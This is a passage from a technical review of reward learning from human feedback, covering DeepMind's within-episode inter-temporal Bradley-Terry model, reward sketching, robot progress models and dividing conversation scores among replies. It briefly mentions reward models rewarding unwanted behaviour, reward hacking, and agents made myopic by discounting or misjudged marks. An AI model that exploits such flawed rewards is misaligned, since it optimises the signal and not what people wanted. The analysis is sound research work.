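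*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that learns a scale for each pair from the votes. It shrinks the reward gap for ambiguous pairs and widens it for clear ones. With a minimum scale of 0.1, a pair that splits 60–40 could get a gap of 0.04, while Bradley-Terry would give it 0.4. The method improved a language model and agents in robot simulations, but when raters split because a large difference is hard to see, it underestimates that difference even more than Bradley-Terry does.

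Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise vary by prompt and use raters' statements about how strongly they prefer an answer. They modified direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. An AI judge preferred their version to ordinary DPO in 68% and 65% of cases on two sets of prompts, but that version also corrected for answer length, so the gain doesn't come from the noise estimates alone. They prove that known preference strengths can separate noise from utility given suitable sets of comparisons. However, most of their prompts had only one pair of answers, and they say their estimates may partly reflect other errors. Their method also assumes that all pairs for a prompt are equally noisy, so it doesn't cover a case like Xing's example.

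*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate how likely it is that the chosen answer in each comparison reflects a known bias. Training then gives less weight to votes that are more likely to be biased. Even when three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer, a model trained this way was more likely to pick the unbiased one than a model trained without the adjustment. But the votes were simulated, and most of the questions had a known right answer. For the tower and cushion sessions, the language model would have to estimate independently which was better, or at least what raters were likely to miss.

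A robot can also try to direct the rater's attention. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a method that assigns each feature an attention weight for each question. The robot decides which features it needs to learn about, then picks trajectories that differ on them. The method requires a list of features, as does Shubatt and Yang's ratio. With such a list, the ratio could supply a multiplier for each pair.

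Which comparisons a rater gets wrong can matter more than how many. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI rater mislabelled 45.8% of pairs in a task where an agent had to balance a pole on a cart, yet an agent trained on those labels still learned the task. When the same share of errors was spread at random, the agent failed completely. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the overall error rate for comparisons of whole sessions how much damage the errors do.

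A more direct check is to measure attention on pairs with a known answer. A developer could take a recording of a tower session, stage a copy in which the agent makes a serious mistake, and record how often raters prefer the original. Repeating this with equally serious but less noticeable mistakes would show how much attention falls. This wouldn't work directly for a tower and a cushion, because the true difference in quality between them is unknown.

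## How do comparisons within a single episode work?

Raters can tell when the tower and cushion sessions were each going well, even if they can't say which session went better. In the tower session, things looked better just before the stack fell than just after. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team based their 2022 method on such judgements, treating each mark of progress or error as a comparison between what came before and after it. They called the resulting reward model the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry (IBT) model because it applies the Bradley-Terry rule to two points in time.

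A comparison within a single episode uses two moments from the same session, with the same house and the same setter. An awkward room or a demanding setter affects both moments, so much of what makes two whole sessions hard to compare cancels out.

### What raters marked

Raters watched recordings from the solver's point of view, with the dialogue alongside, and used the mouse to move back and forth through a session. They clicked on a moment to mark it positive or negative. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes the rating instructions they followed. A moment deserved a positive mark if the solver completed an instruction or made progress toward completing one, and a negative mark if the solver made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant to the instruction.

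The team illustrated this with the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom". Raters might give positive marks when the solver picks up the duck, enters the bedroom and places the duck on the shelf. They might give negative marks if it picks up something else, wanders into a different room, leaves the duck in the wrong place or knocks over other objects. Raters can give these marks without comparing the value of a duck on a shelf with that of a tower.

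Raters chose which actions to mark, but the team asked them to mark everything the solver said. For example, if the setter asks for the ball to go in the box and the solver asks whether that means the white ball or the red one, the question gets a positive mark because it is relevant. If the solver then says "Three beds", that remark gets a negative mark.

The recordings included sessions between two people and sessions between a person and an agent. In a third kind, a second person watched the agent, took control when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed control back. These sessions typically showed a mistake followed by its correction.

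Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode or one every 21 seconds of a five-minute session. Most episodes had a single rater, and the average was 1.2. The team published one episode with marks from six raters but no overall rate of agreement, so we can't tell from the dataset's size how consistently people place marks.

### From marks to utilities

The IBT model takes x_t, the images and dialogue of a session up to moment t, and outputs a utility U(x_t). Without this history, neither a rater nor the model could determine whether holding a cushion counts as progress.

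During training, the program takes an earlier moment with utility U1 and a later moment with utility U2 from the same episode. What it does with them depends on the marks in between:

| Marks between the two moments | Amount added to the loss | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive | −log σ(U2 − U1) | Pushes the later utility above the earlier one |
| Only negative | −log σ(U1 − U2) | Pushes the later utility below the earlier one |
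| None | C × (U2 − U1)² | Pulls the two utilities together |
| Both positive and negative | Nothing | None, because training ignores the pair |

σ(z) is the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so the first two rows are the usual Bradley-Terry loss, comparing two moments instead of two options. C is a constant that sets how strongly unmarked stretches pull utilities together. The table follows the algorithm in the paper's appendix; the formula in its main text uses a different sign convention.

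A simplified version of the tower session shows which pairs count. The solver stacks two objects after one minute (+), knocks them over after two minutes (−) and stacks them again after three (+). Taking one moment from each stretch between marks gives six pairs:

| Earlier moment | Later moment | Marks in between | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | 1:30 | + | Favours 1:30 |
| 1:30 | 2:30 | − | Favours 1:30 |
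| 2:30 | 3:30 | + | Favours 3:30 |
| 0:30 | 2:30 | +, − | Ignores the pair |
| 1:30 | 3:30 | −, + | Ignores the pair |
| 0:30 | 3:30 | +, −, + | Ignores the pair |

Two moments in the same stretch, such as 0:10 and 0:40, have no mark between them, so training moves their utilities closer together. If all three marks had been positive, training would have used all six pairs in the table.

Training leaves out the last pair, even though any rater would prefer a standing stack to no stack. The marks show only the direction of each change, so they don't show whether the collapse undid more than the two successes achieved. Utilities of 0, 1, 0 and 1 would fit the three pairs used in training, but so would 0, 1, −5 and −4. The model has to learn from other episodes that the second stack leaves the solver better off than at the start. A session in which a solver builds a stack without dropping it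 would provide that comparison.

One rater's marks on an episode can't produce the circular preferences that Kivetz and Simonson found in comparisons of health clubs, because utilities that go up by 1 at each positive mark and down by 1 at each negative mark will fit every pair that training uses. This doesn't show that raters are more consistent, since the format gives a rater with circular preferences among three moments no way to record them.

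The size of the step the model learns for a kind of moment depends partly on how often raters mark it. Suppose raters mark half of all moments of one kind as positive and leave the rest unmarked, and the model can't tell the two groups apart. With C = 1, the best-fitting step is 0.22. If raters mark 90% of these moments, the step is 1.1. The team didn't report its value of C, so 1 is only an illustration, but any positive value gives a larger step to the moments that raters mark more often.

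Pairs can also span several instructions. In the cushion session, a rater might give a positive mark for the right answer, negative marks for the wrong answer and for wandering off, and a positive mark for the cushion. The rater has no reason to mark the moment the setter gives a new instruction, so the utility U should stay level there and then rise or fall with the solver's work on the new task. U is therefore more like a running tally of progress and mistakes than a measure of distance to one goal.

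### Extra training and a check on the rewards

The reward model had the same basic design as the agent and started from the parameters of an agent trained to imitate people. While it learned from the marks, its training also continued on imitation and on predicting whether images and language came from the same session.

The team also created artificial examples of failure for the model, which required no extra work from raters. For about a third of the episodes, they either replaced the setter's instruction with one from another session or replaced something the solver had said, so the solver's behaviour usually no longer matched the instruction.

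To see what the model had learned, the team ran it on recordings kept out of training. In one, the setter asked for a row of yellow fruit. The utility rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and when it put the fruit down in the row, and fell when it grabbed a red one. In another, the team replaced the agent's correct answers with wrong ones. The utility fell where it had risen before, but less for plausible wrong answers than for incoherent ones. These are selected examples, and the team gave no figure for how often the model agreed with raters' marks overall.

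### From utilities to rewards

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

r_t = U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t)

Suppose that the utilities at four successive moments are 0, 1, 0.2 and 1.1. The rewards are 1, −0.8 and 0.9, which add up to 1.1. This equals the last utility minus the first, because every utility in between appears twice in the sum, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

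(U(x_1) − U(x_0)) + (U(x_2) − U(x_1)) + (U(x_3) − U(x_2)) = U(x_3) − U(x_0)

An agent therefore can't build up reward by repeatedly knocking over a stack and rebuilding it, as long as the model gives each rebuilt stack the same utility as the one before. Adding a constant to every utility in an episode also doesn't change the rewards.

The sum is exact only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. In training, the team used a discount factor of 0.96, which makes each reward count 4% less for every step of delay. A reward 17 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one, so gaining 1 now and losing 1 after 17 steps is worth about 0.5 to the agent instead of 0.

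### Practising with a recorded setter

An agent needs far more practice to learn from these rewards than people can give it live. The team's main solution was "setter replay", in which software picked a session from the database, restored its arrangement of the house, and replayed the setter's words and movements step by step while the agent acted freely. The reward model then scored what the agent did.

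The agent can't learn to hold a real exchange from recordings, because they can't answer its questions. It can practise only the requests that people happened to make.

The team also tried replacing the recording with a second agent that had learned to imitate setters. Solvers trained this way did as well in live sessions as those trained with recordings. They did worse on a test made from difficult instructions but equally well on an easier one, so the second agent may not have provided enough hard practice.

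In both arrangements, the agent first learned by imitating people, then continued to imitate them while it also learned from rewards.

### How well did the trained agents do?

In the live tests, setters reported after each session whether the interaction had succeeded. The agent succeeded 89% of the time, which the team put at about 93% of the rate for people in the same role. This implies that people succeeded about 96% of the time. An agent trained only by imitation had a significantly lower success rate and took longer to finish its tasks.

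The 162 test situations came from sessions in which setters had tried to challenge the agent. Each agent continued from each situation ten times, and raters judged every continuation a success or a failure. The agent trained with the IBT model did significantly better than the one trained only by imitation. It even beat a larger imitation agent, which had 165 million parameters to its 71 million.

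On an automated test of placing one object next to another, the IBT-trained agent succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent, which had stopped improving with more imitation training. The gains were larger on tasks that involved moving objects than on tasks that involved answering questions.

The team used tower-building to test whether they could repeat the process. They collected 55,000 sessions in which setters asked for some kind of tower, had raters mark them, and trained a new agent. They then collected and marked another 66,000 sessions with that agent and trained a second one. The second agent scored higher than people did on the team's tower situations, but reaching that result on one task took 121,000 sessions with human setters.

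### Does it help to turn marks into comparisons?

The team tested this by training another reward model that used the same marks without comparing moments. At every time step, this model predicted whether a rater would place a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark, and the agent received a reward of 1, −1 or 0 accordingly. This agent did better than the imitation agent but significantly worse than the one trained with the IBT model.

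The team described these experiments as preliminary and didn't identify the cause. Timing may be part of the cause, because a model that predicts marks directly has to find the exact step at which a rater clicked, and raters may click slightly early or late. In the IBT model, a click one second late changes the label only for pairs with a moment inside that second.

The team's other baselines were imitation agents of four sizes, from 5 million to 165 million parameters, and an agent trained on hand-written rewards, with people as a further reference. None of the agents learned from comparisons between sessions, so the results can't show that comparing moments works better than comparing whole sessions. They are good evidence that marks can improve an agent beyond imitation, and some evidence that comparing moments is a better use of marks than predicting them.

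Setter replay could have provided one such test, but the team used it only for training. Two agents could have faced the same recorded setter in the same house, and raters could have chosen between the two resulting recordings.

### Drawing progress as a curve

A different DeepMind group had already compared moments within an episode in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019). People watched a video of a robot arm and drew a curve of its progress towards a goal, from 0 to 1, with a green zone at the top for moments when the robot had achieved the goal. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

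The researchers reported high agreement about which of two moments in an episode was better, but people often used the scale differently. One person might draw a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 when the robot grips a block, while another draws a rise from 0.1 to 0.7. A model that tried to reproduce both curves would get conflicting targets. Cabi and colleagues instead trained their model mainly on the order of moments. If frame q was more than 0.2 higher than frame t on the sketch, they applied this loss:

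max(0, r(t) − r(q) + 0.1)

Here r is the model's reward for a frame. The loss is zero once the reward for frame q is at least 0.1 higher than the reward for frame t, so the model learns the same thing about gripping the block from both people's curves.

This observation is the most direct support for the idea behind DeepMind's later method, because it concerns what people agreed on. But it comes from the researchers' experience, and they give no agreement rate for moments within an episode or for moments from different episodes.

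Reward sketching also gave all episodes of a task a common reference point, which the IBT model did not. Frames above 0.85 on a sketch counted as successes, and training pushed their rewards above 0.9 and those of other frames below 0.7. A green block on top of a red one should therefore get a high reward regardless of how the episode began. This worked because each reward model had a single task with a recognisable end.

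The researchers used 894 sketched episodes for lifting a green block, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting a cloth. The reward models then scored a much larger store of recordings, from which the robot learned without further practice. It lifted ordinary green blocks in 80% of tests and stacked them in 60%. The rates were 50% and 40% with green objects it had never seen. Each of these four rates comes from only ten starting positions. The robot also lifted the cloth in 74% of 50 attempts.

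Early reward models often gave high rewards to behaviour nobody wanted. When this happened, people sketched curves for those episodes and the researchers retrained the model, usually two or three times per task. In a separate experiment, people sketched curves while the robot was learning to insert a USB plug. The robot succeeded more than 80% of the time within eight hours, with about 65 sketches in addition to the original 100 demonstrations.

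Cabi and colleagues warned that sketching suits only tasks in which people can reliably compare two moments. It is a poor fit for walking, because walking repeats the same cycle, and for tasks in which the right speed varies.

### Sorting a trajectory into good and bad parts

People can also judge longer parts of an episode, not just single moments. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes and tests a method by Cui and Niekum in which a robot chooses a trajectory to show to a person, who divides it into good and bad segments. The person only needs to recognise good behaviour, not demonstrate it.

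In the tower session, a rater could cut the recording just before the collapse and again just after it, then label the two outer segments good and the middle one bad. Every action in a segment gets that segment's label, so a few cuts produce many labels, as *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) points out. But the rater has to label every stretch good or bad, including those in which little happens, whereas DeepMind's raters could leave such stretches unmarked.

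*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared Cui and Niekum's method of choosing trajectories with a faster one, using eight-step trajectories in small simulated grids. Cui and Niekum's method learned more from each trajectory but needed much more computing time, and both methods did better than choosing at random. Eight steps on a grid are much easier to divide than five minutes in a house, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well people would sort a Playhouse session.

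Software can now do some of this sorting. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a model that estimates progress picks out weak segments in successful robot runs, such as a wrong grasp or hesitation before an insertion. The robot's paths in these segments were less direct than in the rest of the run. Learning only from the final success would have credited those segments too.

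### Using the clock instead of a rater

Models that estimate progress have become common in robotics, and *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of them. Robots, like the Playhouse agents, need such models because a signal that arrives only at the end of a long task doesn't show which actions helped. The most common way to label progress automatically is to use elapsed time. In a video of a successful attempt, the later of two frames counts as closer to the goal.

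Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called VLAC to look at two frames from one video and predict how much closer to the goal the second is. For frame i of a video with T frames, and a second frame Δt frames later, the label is:

Δt / (T − i)

In a video of 100 frames, going from frame 40 to frame 70 covers 30 of the remaining 60 frames, so the label is 0.5. If the second frame comes from earlier in the video, the label is negative. Zhai and colleagues trained VLAC on more than 4,000 hours of video of people and robots. Robots that practiced with VLAC's predictions as rewards went from about 30% success to about 90% on four real tasks within 200 episodes. These percentages are approximate because the researchers measured success over ten trials.

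Elapsed time is a good measure of progress only if the attempt keeps moving forward. Zhai and colleagues assumed that their training videos showed successful and efficient attempts, and they labelled pairs of nearly identical frames as showing no progress. In the tower session, a label based on time would count the collapse as progress because it happens later than the first stack. *Yuheng* (2026) notes that training on such labels makes models overrate attempts that stall or go backwards.

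Progress is also uneven when nothing goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can jump when a subgoal is reached and plateau for a long time during searching or careful alignment. DeepMind's marks allow for both, since the utility can jump at a mark and training keeps it level between marks.

### Bringing people back in

Among recent methods, *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to DeepMind's marks. People look at two moments from a robot video and label the change between them as progressing (+1), regressing (−1) or stagnant (0). A model learns to predict these labels and adds up its predictions to produce a progress curve, with completion fixed at 1. DeepMind's model works in the opposite order, first estimating utilities and then subtracting them to get rewards.

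In a study by Mao and colleagues, five people each gave three-way labels to about 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when they had to find the exact boundaries between the stages of a task. Mao and colleagues also describe the three-way labels as highly consistent between people, but their main results cover speed and robot performance rather than agreement.

They tested the labels on a towel-folding task with eight stages. The robots learned from 972 recorded attempts, and the researchers used estimated progress to give more weight to the useful parts:

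| How the robot learned | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitating all the recordings equally | 62.1% |
| Weighting by an earlier model, SARM, based on stages of the task | 78.5% |
| Weighting by three-way labels, same weighting method | 92.3% |
| Weighting by three-way labels, improved weighting method | 99.4% |

The increase from 78.5% to 92.3% is the best evidence that the labels help, because the weighting method stayed the same. But the reward model's design also changed, so the labels may not account for all of the increase.

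*Large Reward Models* (2026) uses a trained AI judge instead of a person. The judge sees two frames from one episode in random order, writes a short comparison of them and gives one of the same three answers (+1, −1 or 0).

In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) added labels for individual errors, such as dropping an object or closing the gripper on nothing. Their dataset has 3,156 episodes of a robot handling parcels or medicine bottles. The model's target for progress rises steadily through each stage of the task, falls during an error and then rises again. It falls as fast as it had been rising, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below zero. For example, if progress has reached 0.30 and is rising by 0.01 per frame, an error lasting ten frames brings it down to 0.20. The size of the drop depends on how long the error lasts, not on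 how serious a rater thinks it is.

Wang and colleagues' model missed these targets by an average of 0.011 on parcels and 0.033 on bottles, where errors were more common. SARM, trained on the same targets, missed by 0.018 and 0.035, but it was slightly better at ordering the moments in the bottle episodes. Only 263 of the 3,156 episodes contained errors, and all of them ended in success. The results therefore show how well a model can follow a setback and recovery, but not how well it can follow an attempt that fails.

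### Adding comparisons between episodes

A model can follow the progress of each attempt without being able to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, tested this by combining progress within a video with comparisons between videos. Their full training set had over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. For successful demonstrations, the model learned progress from elapsed time. It also learned to choose between two videos, using three kinds of pair:

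- A better and a worse attempt at the same instruction, such as a success and a failure.
- Videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction.
- A normal video and a version in which part of the action runs backwards.

The researchers could label all these pairs automatically because they already knew which video was better. They then tested different versions of the model on recordings from places that were not in the training data. The second column of the table shows how well the model's scores tracked time within successful attempts. The third shows how well its final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

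| Training | Order within successful attempts | Ranking of different attempts | Average score gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons between videos hardly changed the order within an attempt, which was already nearly perfect, but they doubled the model's ability to rank different attempts. The better scores also helped robots learn. In one experiment on a real robot, Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less. Rewards from *RoboReward* (2026) raised it to 55%, although the larger of its two models had been the most accurate of 22 on RoboReward's own benchmark of robot recordings.

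The progress-only model may understate what DeepMind's method can do. It learned progress from elapsed time, while DeepMind's raters marked errors as well as progress and saw many sessions that went wrong. Liang and colleagues also avoided the hard case of comparing good performances on different tasks, such as building a tower and running an errand with a cushion. They paired two attempts at one instruction, or a video that matched the instruction with one that didn't.

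## What do comparisons within a single episode leave out?

Raters who mark progress and mistakes within a single episode don't have to compare different sessions, such as one involving a tower and one involving a cushion, so their marks don't show which session went better. Raters also mark what they can see at the time, which may mislead them about a step whose benefit comes later, and some qualities of a session don't belong to any one moment.

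### A constant that the marks can't fix

The IBT model's training loss depends only on the difference between two utilities from the same episode. Adding the same number c to every utility in that episode leaves the difference as it was:

(U2 + c) − (U1 + c) = U2 − U1

The loss therefore stays the same too, whatever marks lie between the two moments. Each episode can have its own c. Suppose that each mark moves the utility by 1, and that raters gave the tower session the marks +, −, + and the cushion session +, −, −, +:

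| | Tower session | Cushion session | Higher at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, −1, 0 | Tower |
| With 5 added to the cushion session | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 5, 6, 5, 4, 5 | Cushion |

Both rows have exactly the same loss, so collecting more marks couldn't show which is right.

This doesn't affect the agent's rewards, which are changes in utility. But a developer might also want to use the utilities to pick the best recordings or compare two agents, and the final utilities aren't a sound basis for that. Total gains are better, since the constant cancels. The total gain was 1 in the tower session and 0 in the cushion session. Comparing these gains still assumes that stacking an object is worth as much as answering a question, and no rater compared the two.

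In practice, one network scores every session, so it can't set each session's constant freely. Two tower sessions in similar rooms will probably start at similar utilities. The relative levels of a tower session and a cushion session depend on how the network generalises, and the marks can't correct bad generalisation. DeepMind's team reported no test of whether utilities were comparable between sessions.

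Comparisons of answers to the same prompt similarly don't show how answers to different prompts compare, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that raters should compare answers to different prompts as well. It proves that, under certain assumptions, this makes labels more accurate on average, because the utilities of answers tend to differ more between prompts than within one.

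For example, suppose the difference in utility between two answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of 1. A Bradley-Terry rater picks the better answer about 67% of the time. If prompts differ from one another as much as answers to a single prompt do, the standard deviation for answers to different prompts is 1.41, and accuracy rises to 73%. But the proof assumes that accuracy depends only on the gap in utility. If using different prompts also halved the effect of a given gap on the rater's choice, accuracy would fall to about 63%, which is lower than for answers to the same prompt.

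Comparing whole trajectories has the opposite weakness. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) examines what a developer could learn from unlimited comparisons by raters who follow the Bradley-Terry rule. Comparisons of trajectories from their starting points reveal the differences between total rewards, but do not fully determine how each total is divided among the steps. Comparisons of every pair of fragments, including a single step against an empty trajectory, would determine the reward for every possible step. Nobody could ask raters all those questions, and many would again require them to compare a tower with a cushion.

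### Steps backwards that lead forwards

Suppose the setter wants a tower with a red block at the bottom, and the solver has put the red block on top. The solver has to take the tower apart and rebuild it. DeepMind's instructions allow a positive mark for taking it apart, since this brings the solver closer to completing the request. But a rater may notice only that the tower is coming down. Even if this rater marks the step as positive, the reward model has learned from many other sessions in which a tower came down by mistake.

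The table below shows what happens if the solver removes two blocks and then puts three in place, with ten time steps between actions. Each correct placement adds 1 to the utility. The last column uses the team's discount factor of 0.96.

| Effect of removing each block | Total change in utility | Value to the agent at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Utility falls by 1 | +1 | −0.73 |
| No change | +3 | +0.93 |
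| Utility rises by 1 | +5 | +2.60 |

Leaving the wrong tower alone is worth 0. In the first row, the agent would do better by leaving it alone than by rebuilding, even though rebuilding ends with a higher utility, because the losses come first and the discount shrinks the later gains. The agent also learns by imitating people, which might counteract this incentive.

DeepMind's team acknowledged in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters may focus on judgements that are easy to make at the time, and that the team's method treats every mark as equally important. If raters misjudge intermediate steps, this could produce "myopic agents" that avoid an action raters have often marked as a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. The team did not measure how often this happened.

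As a remedy, they suggested collecting and modelling judgements over long interactions, but they warned that feedback would then be scarce. In their own dataset, raters placed about 14 marks on each episode. One verdict per episode would have produced about a fourteenth as many labels, and comparing the episodes in pairs, using each episode once, would have produced half that number. Each label would also be harder to learn from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that working out which steps deserve credit is harder from preferences between full trajectories than from preferences between short segments.

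Some robotics researchers have recently changed what people record about each moment instead. For *HELP* (2026), annotators mark progress against a written plan for the task and can record the size of each change as well as its direction. If the plan begins with taking the tower apart, removing a block counts as progress. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) describes labels in which an attempt gets temporary credit that can be revoked later. DeepMind's raters could move back and forth through a recording, so they could have judged an action by what followed, but they weren't instructed to.

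More detailed labels don't necessarily take longer to produce than numerical scores. In *Grana* (2026), 12 people annotated robot recordings. Marking the subtasks and the quality of the robot's actions took them an average of 1.5 minutes per minute of video, while entering progress values directly took 2.6 minutes. The progress curves produced from the subtask and quality labels can drop suddenly after a slip without erasing credit for subtasks the robot has already completed.

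### When the instruction changes

DeepMind's raters judged progress towards the current instruction, and a typical session had several instructions. If the setter asks for a duck on the shelf and then wants it on the bed, lifting it off the shelf changes from a mistake to progress. The reward model can account for this change because its input includes the dialogue. But the total for the session depends on how many instructions there were and how many visible steps each one had. An agent that completes three short tasks may get more positive marks than one that completes a single difficult task.

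In setter replay, the recorded setter moves on when the original solver is ready, not when the new agent is. A slower agent could still be carrying the duck when the recorded setter asks what colour the wardrobe is. Delivering the duck would then be irrelevant to the current instruction, and irrelevance was one of the reasons raters had for giving a negative mark. The team didn't report how often agents fell behind like this.

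Robotics researchers often deal with changing goals by dividing a task into stages. *SARM* (2025) explains that labels based on elapsed time can give the same state, such as a fully flattened shirt, progress values from 0.2 to 0.8 in different episodes. Annotators therefore cut each recording into subtasks, and each subtask received a share of the progress scale equal to its average share of the time. If flattening comes first and takes 40% of the time on average, a flattened shirt always gets 0.4. These shared values also set the constant offset between episodes.

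It works because its episodes all share the same stages, whereas Playhouse sessions don't. A developer could still estimate progress separately for each instruction, much as the stage-based methods described in *ProgressFlip* (2026) do for each subtask. But each instruction would have its own unknown constant, so a session with four instructions would have four unknown constants instead of one.

### Faults that no single moment contains

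Suppose an agent correctly calls a wardrobe white in the first minute and wrongly calls it brown in the fourth. Raters give one positive and one negative mark, as they would if the answers were about different pieces of furniture, so the marks don't show that the agent contradicted itself. Smith and colleagues' raters judged whole conversations, so they could notice when a chatbot contradicted itself.

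Raters' marks can miss tone entirely. An agent may be slightly curt throughout a session without making a clear mistake. If its replies are correct and relevant, DeepMind's instructions call for a positive mark on each one. In stretches without marks, training pulls the utilities together, so it treats an unpleasant manner that nobody marks as no change. A rater who judged the whole session could take the manner into account, although a developer couldn't tell from that judgment alone that manner was the reason.

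### Adding judgements between episodes

Training a reward model on both kinds of comparison is one way to fill these gaps, though recent experiments with robots give conflicting estimates of how much it helps. The clearest gain is in ranking, where Liang and colleagues' Robometer ordered different attempts twice as well when its training included comparisons between videos.

Liang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in simulation. Adding comparisons between videos, without any failed attempts, raised the ranking score from 0.63 to 0.74 but slightly lowered the score for ordering moments within successful attempts, from 0.96 to 0.90. With failed attempts included, the two scores rose to 0.92 and 0.98. On two simulated tasks, robots also learned faster with rewards from this last model than with rewards from the other versions.

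In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of judgement more directly. They started with a model that had learned from elapsed time in successful runs to score progress from 0 to 1. They then trained it further on either preferences between whole runs or comparisons within a run. For example, if a robot drops a cup it was moving to a shelf, its progress is hard to score but is clearly lower than just before the drop.

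Robots then practised four simulated tasks using each model's scores. The second column below gives their average success during practice. The third shows how often the model correctly scored the moments that followed a lasting setback, in recordings kept out of training, and the fourth shows how much its scores varied within a run.

| What the reward model learned from | Robots' average success | Setbacks scored correctly | Range of scores within a run |
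|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 19.6% | 42% | 0.593 |
| Elapsed time and preferences between runs | 19.4% | Not given | Not given |
| Comparisons within runs | Below the combination in the last row on all four tasks | 59% | 0.002 |
| Elapsed time and comparisons within runs | 36.7% | 54% | 0.510 |

The model that continued with only within-run comparisons was the best at recognising setbacks, but its scores barely changed, so they gave the robots almost no guidance. Elapsed time supplied the missing scale. The IBT model's scores wouldn't necessarily shrink in this way, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between marked moments widens, while Nie and colleagues only required a minimum gap.

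Preferences between runs added nothing here, which seems to conflict with Robometer's results. This may be partly because the two teams mostly measured different things. A model that ranks attempts has to score them on a common scale, while one that guides a robot from one moment to the next has to get the changes in score right. Nie and colleagues' robots also received a separate reward for completing the task, so they already had some information about which runs were better. But this doesn't explain why Liang and colleagues' robots learned faster. The disagreement could also come from the choice of tasks, since one experiment used only two and the other four.

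### Spreading one score over a conversation

Developers can also start from a verdict on the whole conversation and divide it among the replies. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit Multimodal Feedback*, did this with 1,656 video conversations between people, averaging 31 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. The researchers trained a reward model to give each reply a score r_t so that the scores added up to the overall rating R, by minimising:

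(R − Σ r_t)²

A conversation's rating can be divided among its replies in many ways. A rating of 6 for three replies could be 2 + 2 + 2 or 9 − 3 + 0. Similar replies appear in other conversations, which narrows the possibilities, but the model still tended to give every reply nearly the same score. The researchers therefore added a second signal, whether the listener's face showed a positive expression during the reply, and called the combined method GELI.

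They used the resulting rewards to train the language model Llama 2, and had 300 people judge its replies. The table gives the share of replies that met three of the eight criteria:

| Source of the rewards | Positive | Would talk to it again | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 2) | 27% | 28% | 80% |
| Overall rating only | 16% | 11% | 69% |
| Facial expressions only | 25% | 26% | 90% |
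| Both | 44% | 42% | 81% |

The combination did best on six of the eight criteria, while the overall rating alone made the model worse on all eight. This is a reason for caution about DeepMind's suggested remedy, because an overall rating of a long interaction may be of little use without some evidence about its parts. But Lee and colleagues trained each version only once, and their raters judged one reply at a time, so the results can't show whether whole conversations became more consistent or better in tone.

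A language model can also divide the score. In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini read each conversation and its final rating, then assigned positive or negative amounts to the replies. One version also received descriptions of the listener's voice and expressions. On the same video conversations, 21% of raters' answers favoured talking again to a model trained with this version, compared with 23% for GELI and 16% for the original Llama 2. On emotional-support conversations, the figures were 40%, 31% and 17%, in the same order. The new method avoids GELI's hand-written rule about facial expressions, but it isn't consistently better than GELI. Small changes to the prompt can noticeably change how the language model divides the score.

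The rule for dividing a score among utterances can also keep a harmful one from being penalized. *SAVOIR* (2026) describes a common approach for training agents in social situations, in which a language model gives each utterance a share between 0 and 1, and the utterance's reward is that share multiplied by the overall score. In a conversation that scores 9 out of 10, a rude remark therefore receives at least 0, even if it is the reason the agent missed the tenth point. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) uses similar shares but adds separate scores for maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge, so an agent that reaches its goal by being unpleasant can lose reward on those scores.

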